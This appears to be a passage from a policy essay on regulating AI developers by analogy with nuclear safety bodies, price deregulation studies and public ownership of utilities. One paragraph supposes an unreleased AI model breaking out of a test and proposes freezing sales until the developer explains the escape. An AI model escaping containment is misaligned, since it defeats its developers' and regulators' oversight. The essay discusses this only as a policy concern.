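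A similar body for AI would lack some of INPO's advantages. Electricity companies rarely competed for the same customers, so they could tell each other about their mistakes, whereas AI developers guard their methods from one another. AI developers are also less affected by one another's problems than nuclear plant operators are. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, some of its users promised to switch to Anthropic, and after the attack on Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI.

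Reliance on a voluntary industry body is under strain even in the nuclear industry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers, although another hopes to. Membership is voluntary, and one consultant said that businesses question any cost that does not add to profit. Meanwhile, the NRC's chair has justified plans for fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. A regulator should no longer be allowed to rely on a voluntary body when companies stop joining it.

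Google has proposed a safety body for AI that would not control prices. According to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*, the industry would pay for the body and a federal department would supervise it, as with FINRA, the brokers' regulator. It would set standards for the most capable models and check compliance before release, which would make it stronger than INPO, the nuclear power industry's safety body. But a body that depends on the companies' money needs rules on who sits on its board, and FINRA's experience with its public members suggests that such rules are not enough on their own.

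### Plant safety after price deregulation

From the late 1990s, many US states stopped setting the price of electricity from power plants, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in wholesale markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the sold reactors.

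Her measures included unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety improved while the plants produced more electricity. She argues that a running reactor earns large profits in a competitive market, so its owner loses a great deal whenever a safety problem forces a shutdown. A utility that can recover its costs regardless has less reason to prevent such problems.

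Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, rechecked the evidence on unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as errors in data and method. The estimated safety benefit of deregulation became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms in the same journal. The dispute is about whether ending price control made plants safer or made no clear difference, and neither study found that it made them more dangerous.

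In an article about her study, Hausman (2014) warned that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume that small incidents are correlated with it. She also expected her result to hold only where a strong regulator can close unsafe plants, and thought it might not hold at plants that are about to close anyway.

Taylor and Wolak worried that rare spikes in electricity prices could tempt a reactor's owner to put off a safety shutdown. Running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour, and in Texas in the summer of 2011 the price of electricity reached $3,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns its owner about $40,000 an hour above running costs at an ordinary price of $55, and nearly $3 million an hour at $3,000. An AI developer that has a better model than its rivals for a few months faces a similar temptation.

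The incentive Hausman describes is weaker in AI. An unsafe reactor stops producing electricity, but a developer whose unreleased model breaks out of a test can go on selling its other models. A safety regulator for AI would have to tie revenue to safety, for example by freezing sales of a company's newest model until the company has explained an escape.

### Public ownership

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, would go beyond regulating private owners. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), they argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors give up on them, instead of letting them collapse. They say the companies may never make a lasting profit because new models cost a great deal and lose their value within months, and free competing models, many of them Chinese,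 are only a few months behind.

One proposal would split each AI company in two. A public agency would do the research, much as national laboratories do, with Congress overseeing it. Computing would run like a public water or electricity service, under local or regional ownership and with strict rules on fees. The proposal cites the public AI laboratories that already exist in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. The Senate's sovereign wealth fund bill, by contrast, would leave half of each company in private hands.

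Public ownership would remove shareholders, so directors would no longer have to weigh shareholders' profits against other people's lives. Schneier and Sanders also think that cooperation could replace rival training runs. But their plan depends on the companies failing, and Anthropic was able to list its shares in November. A company racing ahead with a profitable and dangerous model would not come under public ownership.

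Retaining staff would also be difficult. Schneier and Sanders propose cutting the highest salaries to civil-service levels and accept that some people would leave. If private laboratories were still hiring, the most important researchers might go to a company with weaker controls.

Experience with electricity partly supports public ownership. Phenomenal World reports that publicly owned utilities charged households less than private ones every year from 2000 to 2024. This may be partly because the federal government sold them cheap hydroelectric power. Low prices are also not evidence of safety, and a government could race against China as eagerly as a company races against its competitors.

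A publicly owned laboratory would therefore need an outside safety regulator as much as a private one. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority must get NRC licences for its reactors, as private operators must. The NRC has no such authority over the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. A statute that created a public AI laboratory should put it under an outside regulator, as the Tennessee Valley Authority is, because officials will be tempted to exempt their own project on national security grounds.

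### How well AI fits the model

Price control makes most sense where customers have no alternative. Before his article with Sitaraman, Narechania argued that machine learning has some features of a natural monopoly, since a developer must spend a huge amount before its first sale. But several companies now sell similar models, and Schneier and Sanders write that competition is already pushing prices down. Sitaraman later wrote in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had matched or beaten the largest American companies with a fraction of their resources. The utility model fits cloud computing, which three companies dominate, better than it fits AI developers.

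Public utility regulation would suit AI developers better if a government limited their number to slow the race between them. The remaining developers would face little competition, so customers would need protection from high prices. A legislator who proposes such a limit should plan for price regulation at the same time.

A common objection to any AI regulation is that AI changes too quickly. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's structure is changing much less than its products, and that waiting gives the largest companies time to entrench themselves. Their reply works for ownership rules but less well for price regulation, because a utility's plans often cover three to five years. If a major model appears roughly every 110 days, a developer could release ten or more between reviews, and the commission would be setting prices for products that nobody had designed when it held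 its hearings.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken utility regulation. A commission could hardly keep prices up or restrict access to a dangerous capability if a free model offered nearly the same thing. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that openness does not guarantee competition. Meta gives away PyTorch, which many researchers use to build models, and benefits because their work then fits easily into Meta's own systems. The largest open models also require expensive computers, which many users will rent from cloud companies that a commission could regulate.

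An American commission cannot set prices or approve investment for foreign developers such as those in China, but it can regulate the American data centres that run their models for American customers. Any equal-access rule for the cloud should therefore require providers to refuse service when the safety regulator orders it. Otherwise, a cloud company could be legally required to run a model that the regulator had forbidden American developers to release.
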